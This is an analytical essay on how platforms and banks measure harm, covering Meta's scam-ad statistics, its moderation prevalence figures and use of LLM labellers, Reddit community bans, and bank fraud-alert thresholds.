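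In December 2024, Meta estimated that it was showing users 15 billion ads with clear signs of fraud every day. It earned about $7 billion a year from them. Reuters also reported that, in the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

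### The Ad Library searches in Japan

In 2024, Japanese regulators were angry about the large number of scam ads, many with fake celebrity endorsements made by AI. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. It began removing more scam ads there, and its staff worked out how the regulators were judging the company.

The regulators were using the Ad Library, where anyone can search the ads on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. Meta's staff described these searches as a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling scams. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the suspicious ads that came up. In one document they wrote of managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads. In others they wrote that they wanted problem content to be "not findable"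 for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

Staff found fewer than 100 such ads in the last week of the effort and none in its last four days. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a legislator from the governing party, told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not make verification compulsory, but Reuters did not establish that the cleaner search results were the reason. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

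Stone replied that removing scam ads from the library is not misleading, because Meta removes them from its platforms at the same time. He added that when fewer scam ads show up in the library, there are fewer on the platform. The first point is correct. Nobody in Japan would see a deleted ad again, which distinguishes this case from that of the police departments that left complaints unrecorded.

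The second point is true only if the searches find a representative sample of scam ads. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. If staff delete those 500, the number found by the searches falls by 100%, but the number running falls by only 5%, to 9,500. Before the clean-up, a regulator could use the searches to roughly estimate the total. Afterwards, the searches showed only that Meta had removed the ads they covered. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

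The real fall in Japan may have been much larger than 5%, since Meta was also removing ads in other ways, and the regulators' keywords may have covered most of the scams. The documents that Reuters describes do not show how large it was. A regulator could have checked by searching for words that Meta had no reason to expect. Better still, it could have asked for a random sample of the ads people in Japan were shown and had independent reviewers label them. Meta uses a similar method to estimate the prevalence of harmful content among ordinary posts.

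Meta also changed the library so that searches return only active ads by default, which leaves out ads it has already blocked. This gives a more accurate picture of what is running today, but anyone who compares a new search with an old one will see fewer ads even if nothing else has changed. Meta's software also rechecks every ad that appears in a new search, which catches some fraud that the first check missed. Ads that nobody searches for don't get this extra check, so the library understates how much fraud is on the platform.

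### How ads blocked in Taiwan reached other countries

In 2023, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. When Meta failed to satisfy the regulators, they extended the requirement to all advertisers in 2024. They threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad, and Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan.

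Reuters reports that, in Meta's own tests, scam ads immediately fell by as much as 29% in countries that required advertiser verification, including Taiwan and Singapore. But Meta recovered much of the lost revenue because the blocked ads continued to run in other countries. Staff wrote in March 2025 that revenue "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that this "would go for harm as well."

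This displacement by place was caused by the deployer's own software, without any action by fraudsters. Suppose a fraudster has a budget of $900 a day and has selected Taiwan, Malaysia and Canada, and the delivery system spends $300 in each. When Taiwan blocks the ad, the system spends $450 in each of the other two. Taiwan records a complete success, but the fraudster still spends $900 a day.

Scammers who move their ads to another country can get more views for the same money. If a thousand views cost $10 in Taiwan and $5 in Malaysia, $300 buys 30,000 views in Taiwan and 60,000 in Malaysia. The harm may not double, because it also depends on how many viewers respond and how much they have to lose. Some scams are also harder to move, such as an ad that uses a Taiwanese television presenter, which is of little use in Canada unless the fraudster makes a new version.

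Jeff Horwitz of Reuters found the same difference between countries in November 2025, when he tested Meta's controls by buying ads that promised a return of 10% a week. He could not run them in Taiwan or Singapore because both require verification. The ads ran in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, where more than 20,000 people saw them. He told those who responded that he was a reporter and that the offer was too good to be true.

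These records are better evidence of displacement than anything from the supermarkets. Meta ran experiments, could see the same advertisers in every market, and was writing for its own managers, who would gain little from a flattering account. Its staff concluded that unless Meta enforced verification globally, it would be relocating scams instead of fighting them. The main gap is the size of the effect, because Reuters gives neither the scale of the experiments nor the share of the harm that moved. The phrase "much of the lost revenue" implies less than all of it, so displacement was probably partial, as in most of Hesseling's studies of crime prevention.

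Taiwan's own figures look far better than Meta's 29%. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut the rate of investment scam ads by 96% and of impersonation ads by 94% over the past year. Both sets of figures can be right because they differ in three ways.

| | Meta's tests | Taiwan's ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Ads counted | Scam ads in general | Investment scams and impersonation |
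| Measures included | Verification | Verification, fines, the government's own AI scanning, a public reporting portal and partnerships with companies |
| Period | Immediately after the change | About a year |

The difference in ad types alone could explain the gap. If investment and impersonation scams made up about 30% of all scam ads, a 95% fall in those would reduce the total by about 29% even if every other kind stayed the same. The ministry's figures also compare one year with the year before, so they reflect anything else that changed between the two. Still, falls of over 90% are too large to dismiss as ordinary fluctuation, and the simplest explanation is that people in Taiwan saw far fewer of these ads.

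King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026) reports that Meta removed more than 3.1 million scam ads in Taiwan in the first half of 2026, but that "one-page shopping scams", in which a single web page poses as an online shop, rose by 733%. Fraudsters may have switched from fake investments to fake shops, or Meta may have become better at finding the fake shops.

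Verifying all advertisers everywhere would remove scammers' easiest way to avoid the checks. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to introduce, and that it would lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking advertisers. It decided to verify everyone only where the law required it. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that other tools are more effective.

One of Meta's analyses found that verified advertisers still produced half as much problem advertising as unverified ones. Consultants hired by Meta found that fraudsters in China use AI to forge documents and can easily buy accounts. Meta also estimated that its users face 22 billion scam attempts a day through free posts, listings and messages, more than they face through ads.

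### Fewer reports from users

Meta most often cites the number of scam ads that users report. Its *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) puts the fall in this number at more than 50% in 15 months. The count has an advantage over the Ad Library searches because it comes from people who saw the ads in their own feeds. But it depends both on how many scam ads people see and on how often they recognise and report one. There are several reasons to think this second factor, the detection rate, changed.

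Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes frauds that people seldom report. One network posted sentimental AI-generated images to find people who would respond, then told them they had won a prize and asked for a fee. Most people took the images for ordinary junk. Another network posed as animal-rescue charities, whose donors expected nothing in return and so never learned that they had been defrauded. Meta concludes that platforms cannot rely on user reports alone.

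The same publication credits Meta's detection systems with helping to cut user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. As these defences improved, fraudsters began posing as doctors, soldiers, aid workers and financial advisers, whose identities are harder for victims to check. This change would reduce reports even if the number of scams stayed the same. In the hypothetical example below, users report one in ten scams that impersonate a celebrity, but only one in 25 that impersonate a local professional.

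| Person impersonated | Scam ads before | Reports before | Scam ads after | Reports after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 20 |
| Local professional | 0 | 0 | 800 | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 52 |

Reports about celebrities fall by 80% and reports overall by 48%, close to Meta's two figures, while the number of scam ads does not change. The example is extreme. Meta surely stopped some of the celebrity scams outright, and its tests of the penalty bids also support a real reduction, since users' willingness to report is unlikely to have changed much during a test. But the example shows that a halving of reports is, by itself, weak evidence that there were fewer scam ads.

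People may also stop reporting because it is difficult or does no good. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Those reports were about messages, not ads, but someone whose report about a message is ignored or rejected may not bother to report an ad. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram lacked simple ways for users to report illegal content. Consumer groups have since reported ads to Meta as illegal, and Meta rejected their reports on nearly 43% of them, according to *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026) by BEUC, the European consumer organisation to which the groups belong.

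Meta promised a reporting tool that users can reach in two clicks, and the European Commission made that promise legally binding on 30 November 2026, according to GeekRadar's *The EU wants Meta to tackle scam ads before they reach* (2026). The easier tool could soon increase the number of reports in Europe even while scam ads become rarer, just as better cameras can increase the number of logged thefts while thefts fall.

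### What 159 million removals mean

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Many people would have lost money if Meta had left the ads up. But the number of removals does not measure how much fraud remains, because it rises both when Meta becomes more vigilant and when fraudsters place more ads. If a fraudster posts the same ad ten times, opening a new account after each ban, the total goes up by ten.

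The 92% is the share of removed scam ads that Meta found itself, so it leaves out every scam ad that Meta missed. Suppose fraudsters place 100 ads. Meta finds and removes 46 itself, removes four more after users report them, and leaves the other 50 running. Its rate is 92%, because it found 46 of the 50 ads it removed. If Meta ignored all user reports, it would remove only 46 ads, and the rate would rise to 100%.

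Even when Meta removes an ad before anyone reports it, people may already have seen it. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026), Meta removed about 5.9 million scam ads in 2025 after reports from Debunk.org, a Lithuanian centre that analyses disinformation and has a special status for reporting illegal content under EU law. Debunk.org estimates that these ads had a combined reach of about 2.34 billion. That is an average of about 400 per ad.

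If Meta found 92% of the 159 million ads itself, it removed only about 12.7 million in response to reports. Debunk.org's reports would account for nearly half of these, though the proportion is rough because the two organisations may count ads differently. Even so, one small centre found millions of ads that Meta's systems had missed, which suggests that many more remained where nobody was looking so carefully.

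### Revenue and victims' losses

Meta has used a more informative measure internally, the share of its revenue that comes from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods. This share can include revenue from ads that users don't recognise as scams, although Meta still has to identify them. Staff estimated the share at 10.1% for 2024, and managers planned to reduce it to 7.3% by the end of 2025. Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it covered many legitimate ads, and declined to give a newer figure. The Record reports that a Meta representative at a later briefing also called the estimate misleading and offered no alternative.

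Even this target would have been easier to reach than it looks. Meta's revenue grew from $164.5 billion in 2024 to more than $200 billion in 2025. If income from prohibited ads had stayed at its 2024 level of about $16.6 billion, its share of revenue would still have dropped to about 8.3%. Growth in legitimate advertising would therefore have taken Meta nearly two-thirds of the way to its target, and cutting the prohibited income by about 12% would have covered the rest.

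A campaign against Chinese advertisers shows that Meta can achieve much more. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese revenue. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. This fall and rebound are good evidence that the campaign worked while it lasted. Reuters linked the decisions to disband the team and lift the freeze to an intervention by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

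Showing whether people lost less money requires a count of losses, and the independent figures are too old to test Meta's claims. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, according to Reuters. In a letter to Zuckerberg, the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a group of members of the US Congress, gives the same 54% as a share of scams, not losses. The two shares can differ widely because a few large frauds can account for much of the money. The caucus also states that fraud in the United States has more than tripled since 2020 and that, in 2024 data, 70% of reported contacts through social media ended in a loss.

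Meta says user reports began to fall in the second half of 2024, so these figures mostly cover the period before the decline. They show that the problem was very large but not whether it has since shrunk. A rise in total fraud would not prove that Meta had failed either, because scams also arrive by telephone, text message and email. The banks that process the payments can better see what victims lose, however the fraudster reached them.

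Many of the fraudsters work in large compounds in Southeast Asia, some staffed by forced labour. Meta has internally cited an estimate that the compounds cost consumers $63 billion a year. Blocking an ad does not close a compound, and raids may only move it. Meta writes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them", and notes signs that scam centres under pressure in Southeast Asia are reappearing elsewhere. In Sri Lanka, for example, the authorities arrested more than a thousand foreigners with links to cybercrime. Meta argues that disruption is still worthwhile because it raises the fraudsters' costs. This is reasonable, because fraudsters who have to keep moving and replacing their accounts will probably defraud fewer people, though nobody has measured how many fewer.

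### The European Commission's preliminary findings

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of deceptive ads that generated billions of views in the EU. The Commission considers that Meta did not properly assess how likely or serious the risk was, including from AI-generated impersonations of public figures. It also faults Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk and for giving users inadequate tools to report them.

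Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), it said it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts connected with criminal scams in a year. It also cited its use of advertiser verification and of AI tools against celebrity impersonation. The removals are evidence that Meta is acting against scams, but they do not answer the Commission's complaint about the scams that still reach users and what Meta knew about them. The Commission also states that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that scam ads have declined. However, the Commission's announcement gives no yearly counts, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate how much the number of scam ads rose or fell.

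The case was still at this preliminary stage on 4 December. Meta can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be at least $12 billion. In internal documents, Meta had anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, less than the $3.5 billion it was earning every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk.

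The Commission suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. Taiwan's experience suggests that if Meta introduced it only in the EU, scam ads would fall there, but the delivery system would send some of them to countries without verification. People in the EU, to whom the Commission owes its duty, would be better off. Meta staff had already warned in briefing notes for Zuckerberg that if enforcement in one country made fraud worse in others, regulators in those countries would probably crack down too. Reuters could not establish whether he saw the notes.

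## Automated moderation and the number of flagged posts

Meta also removes ordinary posts that break its rules on subjects such as violence, nudity and bullying. Since January 2025 it has removed far fewer of them and made far fewer mistakes. Over the same period, its estimate of how often people on Facebook see violent and graphic content has roughly tripled. Meta says some of that rise is real and some comes from a change in how reviewers label posts, but it does not say in its published explanations how much comes from each. The evidence on banned users comes mainly from Reddit and is more encouraging. Banned communities became less active, although one grew more hostile on its new site.

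### The figures platforms publish

The number of flagged posts usually means what Meta calls content actioned, the posts, comments, photos and videos it acted on for breaking its rules. Meta's *Sharing results* (2024) lists this figure alongside the proactive rate, which is the share of actioned content that Meta found before any user reported it, and prevalence, the estimated share of content views that were of violating content. In 2025 Meta added precision, which *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of actioned content that actually broke the rules.

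Content actioned, like a shop's theft log, falls both when people post less abuse and when the platform finds less of it. The proactive rate, as with scam ads, leaves out whatever Meta missed. For hate speech on Facebook, it rose from 23.6% to more than 97% by 2021. Rosen (2021), the company's head of integrity, acknowledged in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* reports that, according to leaked documents, Facebook's own researchers estimated that it dealt with only 3% to 5% of hate speech. Both figures can be right, because the 97% covers only the posts that Facebook acted on.

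Rosen wanted people to judge the company by prevalence instead, meaning the share of content views that went to hate speech. That share was about 0.05%, after falling by almost half in three quarters. Rosen credited a significant part of the fall to AI, which removed posts it classified as hate speech with high confidence and could show less certain ones to fewer people. A fall in prevalence is a stronger claim than a count of removals, because a post that hardly anyone sees does little harm to an audience. It also fits the researchers' estimate, since most hateful posts can stay up while few people see them.

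### Estimating prevalence from a sample

Facebook (2019) compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. To estimate it, staff sample views, and reviewers label whether the content viewed broke the rules. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. The estimate covers posts that Facebook removed only after people had seen them, as well as posts it wrongly left up or never found.

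If reviewers label 10,000 views and find eight violations, the estimated prevalence is 0.08%, but with so few violations the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.16%. Meta publishes ranges as narrow as 0.07% to 0.08%. Reviewers would have to label a simple random sample of more than a million views to get a range that narrow.

Platforms can measure the prevalence of violating posts with less labour by sampling suspicious posts more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. A model scores each post for risk, and Pinterest draws posts roughly in proportion to their views multiplied by the score. It then corrects for this when calculating prevalence, so the extra suspicious posts do not inflate the result. For the same number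 of labels, the share of violating posts in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as when Pinterest sampled by views alone. User reports would have been a poor substitute for sampling because they correlated only weakly with prevalence.

Labelling errors matter a great deal when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues give this formula:

measured prevalence = *r* × θ + *f* × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true prevalence, *r* is the share of violating views that the labeller recognises, and *f* is the share of harmless views that the labeller wrongly marks as violating. If θ is 0.1%, *r* is 90% and *f* is 0.1%, the measured prevalence is about 0.19%, nearly double the true value. A slight change in how labellers treat borderline posts can therefore shift measured prevalence as much as a real change in what people see.

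### How removals can halve while prevalence stays flat or rises

A hypothetical small platform has a million views a month, of which 1,000 are views of violating posts, so prevalence is 0.10%. The platform also removes 1,000 posts a month before anyone sees them. It then narrows its detection and removes only 500. The effect depends on what the other 500 posts contain and how many people see them.

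| The 500 posts that now stay up | Additional views of abuse | Prevalence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts that the software had removed by mistake | 0 | 0.10% |
| Violating posts with one view each | 500 | 0.15% |
| Violating posts with four views each | 2,000 | 0.30% |
| Abusive posts with four views each, which new rules permit | 2,000 | 0.10% |

The last row is possible because prevalence counts only violations of the rules in force at the time. Meta rewrote its hate speech rules in January 2025 to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). Any figure for hateful content since then covers fewer kinds of posts than the 0.05% that Rosen reported.

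If the software removes half as many posts, the number of mistakes can also halve without the software becoming more accurate. At a precision of 90%, 1,000 removals include 100 mistakes and 500 removals include 50.

### Meta's figures since January 2025

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of these actions might have been wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how it changed its approach in response. It kept searching for illegal content and severe violations, but relied more on users to report less serious ones. It also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and required a higher level of confidence from others before they removed anything.

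Engadget reports that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018. Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

Social Media Today objected that a company which removes far less content will make fewer mistakes, and Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) acknowledges that the number of mistakes rises and falls with the volume of enforcement. Rough arithmetic supports the objection. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was still wrong. If the error rate had fallen from 15% to 10%, mistakes would have fallen by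 only a third at a constant volume. To cut them by 75%, Meta would also have had to make over 60% fewer removals. The comparison is loose because the 75% refers to the United States and the precision figures are global. Still, fewer removals probably account for much of the improvement, though the people whose harmless posts stayed up benefited either way.

Precision measures decisions about pieces of content, so it's a poor guide to how often Meta wrongly deletes whole accounts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that this has happened to Facebook and Instagram users, who often can appeal only to more AI. Meta says people make the final decision on such appeals.

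For most kinds of violation, prevalence hardly changed in early 2025. Many of the posts that Meta stopped removing must therefore have been harmless, permitted under the new rules or seen by very few people. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta blamed on a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose much more. The table shows its prevalence up to the latest figures, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

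| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Increased again | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and new review workflows, which affect labelling |
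| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's explanation for the second quarter of 2025 is the most telling, because a company has little reason to blame its own policy wrongly. Looser enforcement exposed people to more violent content. Meta took steps to reverse this, and better detection may have contributed to the fall at the end of the year. The rise in 2026 could well reflect footage of wars or attacks, although Meta does not name the events.

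The rise in the third quarter of 2025 is harder to interpret. Better-trained reviewers may have recognised more violations without people seeing any more of them, in which case the earlier estimates were too low. A later rise on Instagram suggests how large the error could be. Measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity there rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025, which Meta also attributed to changes in training and workflows. If these changes explain the whole rise and the new labels are correct, reviewers had previously missed about a third of the violating views. Reviewers may instead now be marking more harmless views as violations.

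Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) had already attributed a rise in violent content to better training months before the policy changed, so it would be unfair to dismiss this explanation as an excuse for the new policy. Meta could test it by asking its newly trained reviewers to label an old sample. The original reviewers found violent content in 0.07% of views from late 2024. If the new reviewers found it in 0.15% of the same views, most of the later rise would be due to labelling, but if they also found 0.07%, people really would be seeing more violent content. Pinterest periodically relabels older samples to keep its figures comparable when policies and prompts change.

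### When AI both removes posts and measures what remains

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. Meanwhile, it was giving more enforcement work to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that LLMs had replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta planned for them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for some content by the end of 2026. In internal tests, they made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. But some employees complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of the LLMs' performance, which Meta denied.

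The report for the first half of 2026 credits LLMs with closing gaps in enforcement and so reducing nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. If people labelled the samples in the same way throughout, this is good evidence that users saw less of it. If Meta began to label samples with AI between the two measurements, some of the fall could come from the change in labelling. The report's key takeaways do not mention who or what labelled the samples.

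The greater danger is that the moderation system and the AI labeller miss the same posts. Suppose that out of a million views, 600 are of openly hateful posts and 400 are of posts that express the same hatred in a code word neither system recognises. After enforcement becomes stricter, some users switch to the code word, and the views change to 300 of open hatred and 700 of coded hatred. People see as much hate as before, and reviewers who know the code would report 0.10% both times, but the AI labeller would report a fall from 0.06% to 0.03%. Estimates of precision can be wrong for a similar reason. If an AI mistakes a medical photograph for pornography and removes it, a labeller with the same weakness will mark the removal as correct.

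Pinterest guards against this by keeping its labelling model separate from the models that enforce the rules, and it never uses the labels to remove posts. Before Pinterest publishes a new measure internally, it checks the LLM's results against the majority verdict of three human labels, and people continue to check a random part of each sample afterwards. These precautions greatly reduce the risk that an enforcement error will carry over into the measurement, but they can't eliminate it. Two separate LLMs may both have learned from text written before a code word came into use. Human checkers may not know the word either, unless some of them belong to the group it insults. Training on human decisions doesn't solve the problem either. According to heise online, Meta trained its moderation LLMs partly on reviewers' past rulings in appeals, which could teach them to repeat the reviewers' oversights.

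In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta expects its new systems to cope with code words, emoji meanings and slang, even when these change quickly or vary by region. The systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas the earlier ones covered about 80 languages. An LLM is plausibly harder to evade than a list of forbidden words because it takes account of the surrounding text. But Meta's example is a fake sporting-goods shop that the AI recognised from its low prices and suspicious web address, not from coded language. To show that coded abuse no longer escapes detection, Meta would need to follow the same users as enforcement tightened and have people who know their slang read what they wrote afterwards.

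The prevalence measure misses some abuse however good the labeller is. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* explains that prevalence in this area includes only cases that a labeller can recognise without a deeper understanding of context. If classmates torment a girl by posting pictures of the bridge where her brother died, a labeller who doesn't know about his death won't recognise the posts as bullying, so they won't be counted.

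### What banned communities did next

In 2015, Reddit banned several of its user-run forums, called subreddits, for harassment. The best known were r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked fat people, and the racist r/CoonTown. *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021) reports that many members of r/fatpeoplehate set up replacement forums, which Reddit quickly banned too, while others left the site.

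Chandrasekharan and colleagues examined the effects of the ban in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), using more than 100 million posts and comments. They compiled lists of hateful words characteristic of the two forums and used causal inference methods to estimate how the ban changed members' use of them. More accounts than expected became inactive. Those that stayed active cut their use of the words by at least 80%, and hate speech did not change significantly in the forums that former members moved to. The ban therefore reduced hate speech on Reddit instead of moving it from one forum to another.

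The study could not show what people did after leaving Reddit, and a list of known words misses new ones. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021) instead tracked the distinctive vocabulary of 15 banned communities, whether or not it was hateful. The most active members tended to post less after a ban, while ordinary members often posted as much as before but used less of the community's language. The effect was greatest for white supremacist and fascist communities and slight for dark humour communities. Members who stop using a forum's slang may still hold its views, but newcomers to Reddit will see less of that slang.

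In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020; journal version 2021), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and the other was r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. When Reddit took action against them, both communities set up the new sites and urged members to follow. The researchers compared each community's activity just before and after the move. They also compared what individual users wrote before and after, since a community could look more hostile only because its milder members had stayed behind.

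Both communities shrank, with fewer posts, active users and newcomers, but users who moved from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. This is partial displacement, and the total number of hostile posts can still fall substantially. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts a day on Reddit, 100 of them hostile, and 400 a day after it moves elsewhere, 60 of them hostile. The hostile share has risen from 10% to 15%, but there are 40% fewer hostile posts. Reddit's own figures would show a drop of 100 hostile posts a day, because they leave out the 60 on the new site.

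The strongest argument for removal is that it can reduce the number of newcomers. On a large platform, people can stumble on a hateful community while looking for something else, but they have to seek out a separate website. If 5% of members leave each month, a forum that gains 100 newcomers a month will settle at about 2,000 members. If a ban reduces the newcomers to 40, the forum will eventually shrink to about 800, and each remaining member would have to be two and a half times as harmful to make up for the loss. Ordinary abuse per member is unlikely to increase that much. Serious violence could still increase, because it may depend on a handful of the most committed members, and a ban could make them more extreme while the community shrinks.

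### Measuring harm to the people targeted

Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines the total impact of violating content as the number of views multiplied by the harm per view, and notes that harm is much harder to measure. Prevalence covers only views, so a stranger's view of a death threat counts the same as a view by the person it names. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) notes that the consequences for the person targeted can include serious psychological distress and, in extreme cases, physical violence.

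An average over all views also hides abuse aimed at a few people. Suppose a platform has ten billion views a day, and views of threats against politicians rise from 1,000 to 4,000. Prevalence rises by only 0.00003 percentage points, far too little for any sample to detect. This could help explain why Meta's figures are mostly stable while its critics report sharp increases. Hutchinson's *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) reports a watchdog's finding that violent threats against members of Congress had risen steeply. Such counts are better evidence of what some targets endure than of conditions across Facebook as a whole. The Jerusalem Post's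 *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that Meta disputes that its policy is to blame for at least one such trend, a rise in antisemitic content.

Surveying the targets would give better evidence. Researchers could ask a random sample of people every few months whether anyone had threatened or harassed them, on any platform or by email, and include extra people from the groups that receive the most abuse. They could also ask whether respondents had stopped posting, changed their routines or gone to the police. If threats on Facebook fell but the same people received as many on other sites, the survey would show it. It would also count coded threats if the recipients understood them.

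## Fraud alerts at banks

Banks can measure harm more easily than social media companies, because a fraud usually takes a specific sum from a specific account. But the number of alerts that a bank's fraud software raises is a poor guide to how much criminals steal, and the bank can quickly cut that number by changing one setting. Figures on money lost are more useful, and in Britain they show some kinds of fraud shrinking while others grow. An independent evaluation found that bank transfer scams fell after an October 2024 rule required banks to refund many victims, though some have probably moved to payments the rule does not cover.

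### How a payment becomes an alert

When a customer sends money, the bank's model compares the payment with the customer's past behaviour and with earlier frauds. It may use the amount, the device, the receiving account and whether the customer has paid this person before, and it combines these into a score. The software raises an alert if the score is above a threshold. The bank can then show a warning, hold the payment or have an investigator phone the customer. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, some banks used to rely on simple limits on the amount but now also consider the type of scam and the customer's risk.

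Banks have good reasons to want fewer alerts. Each one takes staff time, and a false alarm can stop an honest customer from paying a builder or putting down a deposit on a house. Investigators who see mostly false alarms may also tire and start approving fraudulent payments. Talking a victim out of a scam can take several calls, some lasting hours, because the fraudster may have spent months gaining the victim's trust. One firm told Frontier Economics that prevention was "almost non-existent" for scams involving small, one-off payments, because alerts on all such payments could overwhelm its staff.

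### Fewer alerts and more missed fraud

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It can reduce its alerts by 60% either by setting a stricter threshold or by using a better model.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Frauds caught | 700 | 500 | 700 |
| False alarms | 4,300 | 1,500 | 1,300 |
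| Frauds missed | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 14% | 25% | 35% |

With the stricter threshold, the bank misses two-thirds more fraud. Its managers could still present the change as a success, because investigators have less to do and a larger share of their alerts turn out to be fraud. The better model cuts alerts by the same amount without missing more fraud, because it is better at telling fraudulent payments from honest ones.

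A stricter threshold can still be worthwhile. The 3,000 alerts it removes include 200 frauds. The average scam payment in Frontier Economics' data is about £750, so if these frauds are of average size, the bank lets through about £150,000 more, or £50 for each alert removed. If staff time and inconvenience to customers cost more than £50 per alert, the bank and its customers are better off overall.

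But whether the bank itself gains from removing the alerts depends on who pays for the frauds it misses. If it refunds nobody, it bears none of the £150,000 loss and gains however little the alerts cost. If it bears half of each loss, it gains only if an alert costs more than £25. A rule that makes banks pay refunds therefore gives them a reason to tolerate more alerts.

One British payment firm increased its weekly alerts by 207% during 2025 and reported that this contributed to a 193% rise in the value of fraud it prevented. Anyone who treated alerts as a measure of fraud would have thought fraud had tripled. Some of the increase in prevented fraud may be due to more attempts, but the additional alerts were clearly finding real fraud.

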